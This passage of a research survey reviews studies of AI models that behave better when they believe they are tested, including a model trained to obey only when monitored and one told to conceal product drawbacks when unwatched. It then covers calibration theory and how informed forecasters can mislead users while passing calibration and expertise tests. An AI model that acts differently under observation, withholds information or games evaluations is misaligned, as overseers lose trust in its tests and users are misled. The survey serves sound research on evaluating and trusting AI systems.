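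The late snapshot's honesty therefore depended heavily on its beliefs about scoring, which is worrying for a user whose most important questions are never scored. However, the evidence comes from a single training run without safety training, and mostly from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also acknowledge that the extra training may have changed more about the models than the intended belief.

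Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war, from 0 to 100, in 32 scenarios. The scenarios varied the chance of success, domestic support, civilian and military casualties, and economic cost. Adding one sentence that told the model it was being tested for alignment with human values reduced the average rating from 20.72 to 7.29, and the average fell for all 20 models. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the models without the sentence, but civilian casualties had the largest influence on 12 of them when it was added. Chupilkin doesn't treat this as evidence of deception, and the questions have no correct answers, so the study can't measure error. But a user who judged these models by their answers in an announced test would have misjudged how they answer otherwise.

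The effect may be growing in some models. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, placed two Anthropic models in a test environment that tempts them to cheat. Adding a line that said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, but reduced the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days and tested only one such line in one environment.

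However, in an OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they examined did worse in safety tests than in similar real situations. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did, and a wrong description lowered its score. This may explain the large effect in Chupilkin's experiment, where the added sentence named human values as the subject of the test.

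Studies of whether models spontaneously suspect a test are harder to interpret. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which language models control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39 per cent of the others. This correlation doesn't show that suspicion made the model safer, because obviously dangerous episodes might prompt both suspicion and caution. In one episode the model concluded that it was in a simulated test where refusal might be the correct behavior, but carried out the dangerous instruction anyway.

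Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it is aware of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked such awareness to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of how the choices changed. Anthropic did suppress the internal signs of awareness in an older model. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that this led to modest increases in some kinds of misbehavior, especially cooperation with misuse, and had limited effects elsewhere.

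Ordinary training may fail to remove this kind of dependence and can even strengthen it. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) gave a model the goal of helping as many people as possible and knowledge of how monitoring works. They then rewarded it for obeying business rules that made it less helpful, such as a rule to recommend an expensive plan to customers who needed the free one. They scored it only in monitored episodes, so a model that always obeyed would earn the same reward as one that obeyed only when watched. Across three environments, the average gap between monitored and unmonitored obedience rose from 1–18 percentage points to 43–95. A comparison model without the implanted values mostly showed no such change, so the result depends on traits that the researchers put there. It still illustrates that a record of scored decisions can't be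 used to distinguish two models that differ only when nobody is scoring.

Telling a model that nobody is watching is also not enough. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) searched 13 open models for one that reliably hid misbehavior from its overseers and found none. They then instructed a model, Kimi K2.6, to pursue sales at the expense of honesty, but only when it was confident that nobody was monitoring it. When a memo said monitoring was off, the model concealed the product's drawbacks from a customer in just 11 per cent of trials, often because it suspected a trap. After further training on documents that made the memo believable, it concealed them in 90 per cent. A test without that training would have missed most of the behavior.

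A direct test of Christiano's construction would hide a few important questions in a long series of routine ones, and none of these experiments did that. Two other studies come closer to the situation of a trusted adviser. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes scenarios in which four leading models assisted with AI safety research, sometimes on work meant to change or monitor the model itself. The evaluators found no sabotage, although some models refused to help with safety research.

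*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) reports how eight models behaved in a classic economic game between a listener and a better-informed adviser who wants a slightly different decision. In theory, such an adviser answers vaguely, revealing only a range that contains the true value. The models instead reported the true value plus a constant that reflected their own preference, so a listener who knew the constant could recover the true value. Models trained to reason at length could work out the vague strategy when told how many ranges to use, and the strongest of them produced it exactly in 84 to 99 per cent of its messages. But vagueness would have left the adviser worse off in 29 of the 32 settings, so the experiment doesn't show how these models would advise a listener when vague answers would benefit the adviser.

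## Acting on calibrated forecasts

Hedge helps a user who has several predictors to choose from. Many users will have only one and must decide how to act on the probabilities it gives. The simplest policy is to treat each probability as true and take the best action given that probability. Whether this is sensible depends largely on calibration, which a user can check from a record of forecasts and outcomes without knowing how the forecaster works or what its goals are.

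### Measuring calibration error

A single forecast is almost impossible to refute. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2022) points out that if a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, nobody can prove it wrong the next day. But over many such days, the share with rain may be far from 70 per cent.

To measure this, the user sorts the days by forecast. If the forecaster gave probability *p* on *n(p)* days, the event should have happened on about *p · n(p)* of them. If it happened on *m(p)*, the gap is the difference between the two numbers, and the calibration error over *T* days is the sum of the gaps:

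calerr(T) = Σₚ |m(p) − p · n(p)|.

| Forecast | Days | Events expected | Events observed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 32 | 27 | 5 |
| All | 100 | 46 | 43 | 7 |

This forecaster's error is 7, or 0.07 a day. An excess of events at one forecast value doesn't offset a shortfall at another, because the formula uses only the size of each gap.

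Calibration is different from accuracy. Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, describe a period when it rains every day in the first half and never in the second. A forecaster who announces 100 per cent every day in the first half and 0 per cent every day in the second is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who announces 50 per cent every day.

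### A forecaster that is calibrated on every sequence

No deterministic forecasting method can stay calibrated on every sequence. An adversary who can work out the forecast in advance can make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. Each forecast then misses by at least 0.5, and all the misses at a given forecast value are in the same direction, so they don't cancel. After 1,000 days the total calibration error is at least 500.

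Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who chooses at random can avoid this. The adversary may know the forecaster's method and the whole history, but not the forecast drawn for the current day. Under these rules, the forecaster can guarantee that its average calibration error becomes arbitrarily small, whatever the weather. Hart (2022) recalls in *Calibrated Forecasts* that journals repeatedly rejected their paper on the grounds that the result "cannot be true". The paper appeared in 1998, seven years after the technical report.

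Hart's own proof begins by reversing the order of play. Suppose the forecaster knows the adversary's strategy, which may itself be random. Each day it can work out the probability of rain and announce it, rounded to one of *N* evenly spaced values. Two kinds of error remain:

- Rounding contributes at most 1/(2N) a day.
- Chance makes the number of rainy days differ from the number the probabilities imply. If the forecaster uses each value on *T/N* days, the typical difference at each is at most ½√(T/N). Over all *N* values this comes to ½√(NT), or ½√(N/T) a day.

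After *T* = *N*³ days, chance also contributes at most 1/(2*N*) a day, so the average error is at most 1/*N*. The forecaster doesn't know the adversary's strategy, but John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that it doesn't need to. In a finite game where both players may randomise, if one player has a good reply to every strategy of the other, that player also has a single strategy that is good against all of them. A forecaster can therefore guarantee an average error of at most 0.1 after 1,000 days and at most 0.01 after a million.

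The minimax proof shows that such a strategy exists but does not construct it. Foster and Hart give a simple one. For each forecast value, the forecaster tracks the surplus, which is the number of rainy days so far on which it announced that value minus the number expected. If some value has a surplus of zero, the forecaster announces that value. Otherwise it finds two neighbouring values where the lower has a positive surplus and the upper a negative one, and chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average surplus zero. Suppose the surplus is 4 at 0.3 and −2 at 0.4. The forecaster then announces 0.3 with probability ⅓ and 0.4 with probability ⅔. Rain would move the surplus at 0.3 further from zero and the surplus at 0.4 closer to it, and a dry day would do the opposite. In both cases the effects nearly cancel on average.

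Foster and Hart call this "backcasting" because the procedure is designed to offset past calibration errors, not to predict tomorrow's weather. So a good calibration record is not evidence that a forecaster knows anything about the weather.

### Why a user can act on the forecasts

Foster and Hart illustrate the practical value of calibration with a traveller in an unfamiliar city. If the local forecasts are calibrated, the traveller can carry an umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds 70 per cent, without studying the city's past forecasts. A more cautious visitor can use a threshold of 20 per cent. Foster and Hart also describe a large online retailer whose forecasting model was uncalibrated, so its buyers had learned to order more than the model suggested. When the retailer switched to a more accurate, calibrated model, it lost money until the buyers adjusted.

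The formal version of this argument uses swap regret. *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (Rivkin, Deo-Campo Vuong et al., 2026) gives the example of a commuter with low swap regret, who could not have saved much time by taking some other single route on all the days she took route A. Foster and Vohra (1997) proved that if a user always takes the best action for a calibrated forecast, their average swap regret approaches zero over time.

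With two actions, the proof takes a few lines. A user can act or refrain. Acting gains 1 − θ if it turns out to be safe and loses θ if it doesn't, and refraining gains nothing. The number θ is the break-even probability, so a user who trusts the forecasts acts whenever the forecast is at least θ. With yₜ equal to 1 on safe days and 0 on unsafe ones, acting on day *t* gains yₜ − θ. If the user had refrained on every day they acted, they would have been better off by

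Σ (θ − yₜ) = Σ (θ − pₜ) + Σ (pₜ − yₜ),

where each sum runs over the days on which the user acted. The first sum on the right is never positive, because the user acted only when pₜ was at least θ. The second is the total error of the forecasts on those days, which cannot exceed the sum of the gaps for forecast values of θ or more. In the same way, the benefit of acting on every day the user refrained cannot exceed the sum of the gaps for values below θ. Adding the two gives

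**swap regret ≤ calibration error.**

If the average calibration error shrinks to zero, so does the average swap regret. For larger stakes, the bound is multiplied by the difference between the payoff from acting when it is safe and the payoff from acting when it is not.

Suppose a user with θ = 0.7 relies on the forecaster in the table, where the "event" is that acting is safe. The user acts on the 40 days with a forecast of 0.8. Acting is safe on 27 of them, which gains 8.1 units, and unsafe on 13, which loses 9.1. The user ends up 1 unit worse off than if they had never acted, which is well within the bound of 7.

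The proof doesn't depend on the forecaster's motives, and the forecaster doesn't need to know θ. Many users with different break-even points can therefore use the same public forecast without keeping weights.

### How many rounds the guarantee takes

Hart's bound of 1/*N* after *N*³ days corresponds to a total error over T days that grows like T^(2/3). For more than two decades nobody found a better guarantee. The best known lower bound on any forecaster's total error against the worst adversary was √T until Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant raised it to T^0.528 in 2021.

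Dagan and colleagues improved both the upper and lower bounds on calibration error. They proved that some forecaster achieves an error of order T^(2/3 − ε), for a small constant ε that they did not calculate, and that an adversary can force an error of at least order T^0.54389, even if it fixes the whole sequence in advance. Where the forecaster in the classical proof rounds the true probability, theirs shifts its forecasts away from that probability so that new errors cancel old ones.

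Dagan and colleagues' proof translates forecasting into a game on a row of cells, which stand for forecast values from low to high. One player points to an empty cell. The other writes a plus or a minus there, and may erase any minus to its left and any plus to its right. A plus marks a value at which the event has happened too often, and the forecaster can offset this by using the same value later, on a day when the true probability is lower. The signs left at the end are errors the forecaster never cancelled. Dagan and colleagues found a way to keep the number of remaining signs low enough to beat the T^(2/3) bound on calibration error.

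In *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*, Zhang (2026) turned this existence proof into an algorithm that takes about T^(7/2) steps. That is efficient by the standards of complexity theory, but a million rounds would take on the order of 10²¹ steps. In October, Dai and Fishelson (2026) gave the first explicit exponent below 2/3, 0.662942288, in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*.

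The table shows roughly how many rounds each rate implies, with constant factors set to 1:

| Growth of total error | Rounds for an average of 0.1 | Rounds for an average of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| T^(2/3), the classical guarantee | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| T^0.662942288, the guarantee of October 2026 | 930 | 860,000 |
| T^0.54389, the lower bound | 160 | 24,000 |
| T^(1/2), for smooth calibration | 100 | 10,000 |

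Only the first row is a guarantee with a known constant. The recent progress on upper bounds makes little practical difference, and the true rate could still lie almost anywhere between the second row and the third. A person who makes one decision a day would wait almost three years for an average error of 0.1 and about 2,700 years, or a million decisions, for 0.01. A system that answers 10,000 questions a day could reach a million in 100 days, but only if someone learned the outcome of every question.

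The last row concerns a more forgiving measure. Ordinary calibration error treats 0.500 and 0.501 as unrelated forecasts. Suppose an event happens on exactly half of 100 days. A forecaster who always says 0.5 has an error of zero, but one who says 0.5001, 0.5002 and so on, never repeating a value, has an error of about 50. Smooth calibration error avoids this jump by pooling nearby forecasts. It is the largest value of

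Σₜ f(pₜ)(yₜ − pₜ)

over all weighting functions *f* that stay between −1 and 1 and change by no more than the forecast does.

Ji and Gu (2026) settled the rate for this measure in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, using proof ideas that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra helped develop. Forecasters with an error of order √T were already known, and Ji and Gu proved that no forecaster can guarantee less than 9√T/155. If the outcomes are fair coin tosses, a forecaster can avoid such an error by slightly biasing its forecasts to offset past errors. Their adversary makes this harder by moving the probability of the event in the direction of the accumulated error. Once that error reaches √T/3, the adversary repeats one outcome until the end so that the forecaster can't reduce it.

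The rate is known only up to a constant factor. The lower bound by itself rules out an average error of 0.01 only for games shorter than about 34 rounds. Calibration distance is the smallest total change that would make the forecasts perfectly calibrated, and Ji and Gu cite an explicit deterministic method that keeps it to at most 2√T + 1. This guarantees an average distance of at most 0.01 after about 40,200 rounds.

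Smooth calibration has another advantage when forecasts influence events. A forecast of a fuel shortage, for example, may lead people to hoard fuel. Foster and Vohra's guarantee fails if the outcome can depend on the forecast announced that day. Foster and Hart show that deterministic methods for smooth calibration still work, because they don't require the forecast to be secret.

However, smooth calibration doesn't protect a user with a sharp threshold. Roth and Shi (2024) give an example in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*. Suppose the forecast alternates between 0.49 on days when acting is safe and 0.51 on days when it isn't. Over 1,000 days, the ordinary calibration error is 510, but the smooth error is only about 5. A user with θ = 0.5 acts only on the unsafe days and loses 250 units. A user whose probability of acting rises evenly from 0 at a forecast of 0.4 to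 1 at 0.6 loses 25.

### Weaker conditions that are enough for decisions

The two-action proof requires only that the forecasts be right on average over the days when the user acted and, separately, over the days when the user refrained. This condition, called decision calibration, is weaker than full calibration. It depends on the user's break-even point, but a forecaster can satisfy it for all users at once.

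Roth and Shi observe that when the forecast is a single probability, each action is the best choice on one interval of forecast values, so errors only need to average out over every interval. If the forecaster rounds to multiples of about 1/√T, there are roughly *T* intervals. Known methods can control that many because the error grows only with the logarithm of the number of intervals. Every user's swap regret then grows like √T, apart from a logarithmic factor. This is slower than the T^0.54389 growth in calibration error that no forecaster can avoid in the worst case, so guaranteeing low average swap regret takes fewer rounds than guaranteeing low average calibration error.

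The advantage over full calibration is greater when a user needs forecasts of several quantities, because the known rates for full calibration worsen rapidly as the number of quantities rises. For forecasts of two quantities, Rivkin and colleagues guarantee every user with *k* actions a swap regret of about √(kT), ignoring a logarithmic factor. They achieve a similar rate for any number of quantities if the forecaster knows the largest number of actions a user might have, but the algorithm takes much longer to run.

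A user may also have to work with a forecaster that satisfies some calibration conditions but not decision calibration. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, derive the most cautious sensible rule for this case. The user considers every way the true probabilities could relate to the forecasts without violating the known conditions, and chooses the policy with the best expected result in the worst of these worlds. The answer depends on what the user knows:

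- If the forecasts are right on average overall, and nothing more is known, the user should ignore individual forecasts and act on the overall average.
- If they are right on average within ranges, the user should act on the average for the range.
- If they are decision calibrated, the user should take them at face value. Further calibration conditions don't change this.

Suppose forecasts between 0.4 and 0.8 average 0.55, and the event happens 55 per cent of the time when the forecast is in that range. A user with θ = 0.6 should not act even when the forecast is 0.75, because the differences between forecasts within the range might carry no information about the event.

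For decision-calibrated forecasts, this is a stronger result than low swap regret, which only rules out large gains from replacing one action with another. Kiyani and colleagues compare the user's way of turning forecasts into actions with every other way, and show that none has a better worst case. However, they assume that forecasts and outcomes come from a fixed distribution, so the result doesn't cover an arbitrary sequence of events.

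The researchers tested the cautious rule with neural networks that predicted bicycle rentals and California house prices. The rule relied only on a weak calibration condition, which networks satisfy automatically when trained in the usual way to minimise squared error. On ordinary test data, caution reduced average utility slightly, from 0.474 to 0.463 for bicycles and from 0.216 to 0.207 for houses. When the researchers changed the outcomes to harm a trusting user as much as the condition allowed, the cautious rule did slightly better than trusting the forecasts, scoring 0.412 against 0.393 for bicycles and 0.166 against 0.155 for houses.

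### Calibrated forecasts that serve the forecaster

These results all concern how well the user uses the forecasts, and none requires the forecaster to reveal what it knows. Suppose an action is safe on 30 of 100 days, and a user with θ = 0.5 gains half a unit from acting on a safe day and loses half a unit from acting on an unsafe one. The forecaster knows which days are safe but wants the user to act as often as possible. It announces 0.5 on the 30 safe days and on 30 of the unsafe ones, and 0 on the other 40.

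| Forecaster | Forecasts | Days the user acts | User's gain | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed and honest | 1 on 30 days, 0 on 70 | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| Informed and strategic | 0.5 on 60 days, 0 on 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Knows only the average | 0.3 on 100 days | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The strategic forecaster is perfectly calibrated, since 30 of the 60 days with a forecast of 0.5 are safe and none of the other 40 are. The user has no swap regret but gains nothing over never acting. No other use of the same forecasts would have done better, because the 30 safe days and the 30 unsafe days in the group of 60 all have the same forecast. If the user refrains when the odds are exactly even, the forecaster can leave one unsafe day out of this group and announce 30/59, or about 0.508, on the remaining 59 days. The user then acts on those days and gains half a unit in total.

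Calibration does limit the forecaster. At least half of the days with a forecast of 0.5 or more must be safe, and only 30 days are safe, so the user acts on at most 60 days. Jain and Perchet (2024) prove a general version of this limit in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*. They study a user who trusts an expert as long as it passes a calibration test and imposes a large penalty when it fails. In the long run, an informed expert can pass with any forecasts it could produce by merging honest ones and announcing their average. If the honest forecasts for rain are 80 and 20 per cent, for instance, the expert can announce 60 and 40 instead, but not 100 and 0.

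Jain and Perchet show that the expert's best payoff equals its payoff in Bayesian persuasion, a standard economic model in which a sender commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal and the receiver knows the rule. The calibration test replaces this commitment by giving the user a reason to believe forecasts that the expert has chosen for its own benefit. They apply this to a financial platform that wants a reputation for precise forecasts but also wants users to stay on the site, and find that the platform may do best by making its forecasts vague.

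A forecaster can merge different kinds of days into one forecast only if it can tell them apart. The forecaster in the last row of the table can't, so any calibrated forecast it makes will be close to 0.3, even if it wants the user to act as much as the strategic forecaster does. Jain and Perchet likewise find that knowledge is valuable to an expert because it gives the expert more room to forecast strategically. This is a serious problem for deferring to more capable predictors, because the more a predictor knows, the more it can hide while staying calibrated.

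Learning from payoffs instead of checking calibration doesn't solve the problem. Jain and Perchet also consider users who, like Hedge, gradually stop taking actions with poor total payoffs. Against such a user, an informed expert can always get at least as much as it could under the calibration test, and sometimes more. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) shows that the problem also arises under weaker calibration conditions. A forecaster that learns from past data can satisfy decision calibration, so that the user has no swap regret, and still do as well for itself as a sender in Bayesian persuasion who knew the true probabilities from the start.

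Real forecasters are never perfectly calibrated, so users have to tolerate some error. In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) ask how a forecaster with its own aims would use that tolerance. The problem reduces to ordinary Bayesian persuasion if no error is allowed. When some error is allowed and the forecaster's payoff depends only on its forecast, its best strategy is to make high forecasts too high and low forecasts too low, and to stay perfectly calibrated in between.

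In the example, an allowance of 5 units over 100 days lets the forecaster announce 0.5 on ten more unsafe days. Only 30 of the 70 days with that forecast are then safe, where calibration would require 35. The user acts on all 70 and loses 5 units, the maximum the two-action proof permits. An allowance of 20 units would make the user act every day. The guarantee therefore still limits the harm, but an average error of 0.1, the level guaranteed by Hart's bound after 1,000 rounds, would allow a loss of up to 100 units over those rounds. The user also couldn't tell from the pattern of errors that the forecaster intended to persuade, because Feng and Tang note that ordinary neural networks often err in the same way at the extremes without any such intention.

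A calibration check would miss vagueness, which creates no gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies, but it would catch cruder kinds of bias. A forecaster that added a constant to its probabilities, as the language models did to their reports in the adviser game described earlier, would soon show such a gap at every value.

### What a user can do about withheld information

Accuracy scores help only if the user has something to compare them with. Measured by squared error, the strategic forecaster loses 0.25 on each of 60 days, for a total of 15. The honest forecaster loses nothing, and a constant forecast of 0.3 loses 21. A user who knew only the average would conclude that the strategic forecaster was skilled. Recalibrating its forecasts wouldn't help. The method in Foster and Hart's *Calibeating* (2022) is guaranteed to improve on another forecaster's squared error by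 the amount of that forecaster's calibration error, which is zero here.

Jain and Perchet's user always takes the action that would be best if the stated probability were correct. A user who committed to a stricter rule might do much better. If the user in the example acted only on forecasts of 0.9 or more, the forecaster could add at most three unsafe days to the 30 safe ones, and the user would gain 13.5 of the possible 15 units. But this works only against a forecaster that can tell safe days from unsafe ones. The same rule would make the user ignore an honest forecaster whose best information never justified a forecast above 0.8.

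The user's own information can also protect them. Suppose the user can recognise 50 of the 70 unsafe days by a visible sign. If the forecasts must be calibrated separately on days with and without the sign, the forecaster has to announce 0 on those 50 days. It can merge only the other 20 unsafe days with the 30 safe ones, at a forecast of 0.6, and the user gains 5 units. Calibration within groups like these is called multicalibration. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) shows that a small, fixed number of groups defined by visible features increases the worst-case error by only a constant factor, since a separate calibrated forecaster can handle each combination of features. If the groups also depend on the forecasts, or their number grows with the length of the game, the worst-case error can rise to about T^(2/3), and the improvement by Dagan and colleagues is no longer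 possible.

Groups also matter when decisions have different stakes. If a calibrated forecaster gives 10,000 actions a 0.99 chance of being safe and knows which 100 will fail, the failures can all be among the most important actions. Keeping a separate record for important decisions would reveal this, but it has the same limits as running a separate copy of Hedge on them.

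## Testing whether a forecaster knows anything

Foster and Vohra's forecaster passes a calibration test while knowing nothing about the weather. Since the late 1990s, economists have looked for a stricter test that would separate informed forecasters from ignorant ones. They have found that such a test exists only under conditions that a user could rarely meet.

Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, use the standard setting, in which a tester called Alice examines a forecaster called Bob. Each day Bob announces a probability of rain, and Alice then sees whether it rains. Her test is a rule, known to Bob in advance, that turns forecasts and outcomes into a verdict of pass or fail. A theory gives the probability of rain after every possible history. An informed Bob knows the true theory and reports it honestly, while an ignorant Bob only wants to pass.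 Two definitions matter:

- A test *passes the truth* with probability 1 − ε if, whichever theory is true, a forecaster who announces it passes with at least that probability.
- A test is *manipulable* with probability 1 − ε if Bob can pick a theory at random in such a way that he passes with at least that probability on every sequence of outcomes.

In the second definition the only chance involved is Bob's own randomisation, so he doesn't need to be lucky with the weather.

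### Why an ignorant forecaster can pass

In 2003 the economist Alvaro Sandroni proved that an ignorant forecaster can manipulate any finite test that passes the truth. A finite test reaches its verdict after a fixed number of days. If an informed Bob passes 95 per cent of the time, an ignorant Bob can pass with a probability as close to 95 per cent as he likes. The proof uses the minimax theorem, as Hart's proof about calibration does:

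1. Treat the test as a game. Bob picks a theory, Nature picks the process that produces the weather, and Bob's payoff is his probability of passing. Both may randomise.
2. Suppose Bob could see Nature's strategy before choosing. Even if Nature randomises among several processes, the mixture is itself a process. Bob announces it, and because the test passes the truth, he passes with probability at least 0.95.
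3. By the minimax theorem, Bob can do almost as well without seeing Nature's strategy. He therefore has one randomised strategy that passes with probability close to 0.95 against every process.
4. Nature could choose a process that produces one particular sequence for certain. Bob's strategy must therefore work on every sequence.

Alice doesn't want to fail an expert whose theory happens to be unusual, so her test has to allow for every theory. As a result, Bob can pass it without knowing anything.

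The proof doesn't construct Bob's strategy, but the strategy is sometimes simple. *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) describes a test that compares Bob's theory with a benchmark, such as the theory that a fair coin decides each day's weather. Bob passes if his theory gave the observed weather a higher probability than the benchmark did. Ten days have 1,024 possible sequences of weather, and the benchmark gives each a probability of 1/1,024. Bob picks one sequence at random, rules it out, and gives each of the others 1/1,023. He fails only if the sequence he ruled out occurs, so he passes with a probability of 99.9 per cent whatever the weather. An honest forecaster who knew that the weather was a coin toss would fail, because the true theory only ties with the benchmark.

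Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem. *Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) extended the theorem to tests that run forever, provided they use only the outcomes and the forecasts Bob actually made. The proof replaces the minimax theorem with Donald Martin's theorem about infinite games and covers every "Borel" test, a class broad enough to include any rule a tester would plausibly write down. Shmaya found two exceptions, but nobody could run either. One is a test whose existence depends on the axiom of choice. In the other, Bob must forecast every day an event that no finite record can settle, such as whether it will rain on infinitely many days.

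Alice could also keep her test secret. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, show that choosing at random among tests of Shmaya's kind doesn't help if Bob knows the odds of each choice. No single strategy beats all these tests, so secrecy has some value if Bob can't anticipate how Alice chooses. That is risky to assume about a forecaster that may predict people well.

### Ways out and what they cost

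Alice can ask for Bob's whole theory on the first day, including what he would forecast after weather that never occurs. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg showed in 2006 that a test of this kind can resist manipulation, but their proof relied on the continuum hypothesis, an assumption about infinite sets that can't be proved or refuted from the usual axioms of mathematics. Olszewski and Sandroni built an explicit test that doesn't need this assumption.

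In this test, Alice fixes an infinite list of sequences, such as all those in which rain eventually stops for good. Around each one she draws a neighbourhood containing every sequence that matches it for a certain number of days from the start. She makes the neighbourhoods so narrow that, excluding the listed sequences themselves, Bob's theory gives them a total probability of at most ½. She then draws narrower collections with totals of at most ¼, ⅛ and so on. Bob fails if the actual weather is not on the list but falls inside every collection. If his theory is true, he fails with probability zero. If he is ignorant, picking a theory at random doesn't protect him, because Alice uses the same list for every theory. Some neighbourhoods are narrow enough to count against almost any theory he might pick, and there are sequences of weather on which he is virtually certain to fail.

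But this can take a long time. In *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) prove that under any test that passes the truth, Bob can delay rejection for as many days as he likes. If he chooses 10,000 days at the start, he will probably avoid rejection throughout them, even if Alice has his whole theory. They also prove that for any probability distribution over the weather, Bob can protect himself from rejection on a set of sequences whose total probability is close to 1. Alice therefore knows that an ignorant forecaster could fail, but she has no reason to expect it. Olszewski and Sandroni make the same point about their own test.

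Alice may instead know something about how the weather works, for example that the chance of rain is either 90 per cent every day or 10 per cent every day. A hundred days of data are enough to tell which, and an ignorant Bob who must commit to one theory in advance can't guarantee himself much more than a 50 per cent chance of passing. But in this case Alice hardly needs Bob, since she can work out the right theory from the data herself.

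Olszewski and Sandroni give a more useful example. They exclude only theories whose forecasts stay too close to 50 per cent, by requiring the average of (*p* − ½)² to exceed some threshold. Bob passes if his theory makes the observed weather at least *K* times as probable as a fair coin would. A true theory from this class will pass over a long enough period. If a fair coin decided the weather, every permitted theory would probably fail, so however Bob randomises, he is likely to fail on some sequence. A process that always produces that sequence belongs to the permitted class, so Bob has no strategy that is safe against the whole class. The class is still too broad for Alice to work out the true process from the data, so an informed Bob can tell her something new.

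Some restrictions don't help. Sandroni and Shmaya consider processes in which the order of wet and dry days doesn't affect a sequence's probability. Finite tests remain manipulable for this class, although an infinite test can work. Pomatto identifies exactly which classes allow a finite test that makes an ignorant forecaster's guaranteed chance of passing as small as Alice likes. Some weighted average of the theories in the class must be far from every one of them. A class containing only the 90 and 10 per cent theories doesn't meet this condition, because no average of the two is far enough from both, and Bob can pass about half the time by picking one at random. The condition holds if the chance of rain is the same every day but could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, because an even average over all these theories is far from each of them. The best test then checks whether Bob's theory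 made the observed weather more probable than such an average did. However, Alice must be right about the class, because she will reject a correct forecaster whose theory lies outside it. She therefore depends on a model of the world, which worst-case guarantees avoid.

Bob may also be unable to compute a strategy, since the theorems prove only that one exists. Olszewski and Sandroni cite a test by Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra that uses only the forecasts actually made but takes a lot of computation to manipulate. That difficulty protects Alice less as Bob's computing power grows, so the test is least reliable against the most capable forecasters.

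### Comparing two forecasters

Often Alice only needs to decide which of two forecasters to follow. She can multiply the probabilities each gave to what happened and prefer the forecaster with the larger product. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein studied a test based on the ratio of these products in 2008. Their result, as summarised in *On comparison of expert* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2017), is that if one forecaster knows the true process, either the test identifies that forecaster or the other's forecasts are close to the truth. Alice therefore loses little when the test fails to pick the better forecaster.

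Suppose the true chance of rain is 80 per cent every day. Ann always says 0.8 and Ben always says 0.5. For each forecaster, multiply together the probabilities they gave to the weather that occurred. After 20 days, 16 of them wet, Ann's product is about 47 times Ben's. In *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019), each forecaster's score is their product divided by the sum of both products, which gives Ann 0.98. (Hedge would give her the same weight if the loss were minus the logarithm of the probability and the learning rate were 1.) Kavaler and Smorodinsky prove that, when one of the two is right, a fixed number of days on which the forecasts differ enough will identify that forecaster with any desired confidence. However, the score only measures how well each forecaster does relative to the other. If a fair coin decides the weather and the two forecasters always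 say 60 and 10 per cent, the one who says 60 will score higher, though both are wrong.

Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart's cross-calibration test groups days by the pair of forecasts that two forecasters announced, then checks how often the event occurred in each group. This would expose the strategic forecaster from the discussion of calibration, who announced 0.5 on 60 days, on half of which the action was safe. An honest, fully informed rival would have announced 1 on the 30 safe days and 0 on the other 30. The test would put these in separate groups, and 0.5 was badly wrong in both.

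Feinberg and Stewart proved that a forecaster who knows the truth always passes, whatever the others do. When an informed forecaster is present, an ignorant one has a chance of passing only for a "topologically small" set of processes. Alice can't infer the odds of exposing an ignorant forecaster from this kind of smallness, as Sandroni and Shmaya point out about similar results.

These results hold only if at least one of the forecasters being compared is informed. Olszewski and Sandroni replied in 2009 that comparative tests can be manipulated too. According to *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2016), the 2009 result is that two uninformed experts can independently pass a comparative test even if the tester has infinitely many observations. So if a user consults several AI systems and they all pass, the user can't conclude that any of them is informed.

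Comparison is even harder when Alice judges decisions, because she sees only the outcome of the option chosen. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) proves that she can find out which of two decision-makers is better, but only by accepting worse decisions.

### Contracts that deter ignorant forecasters

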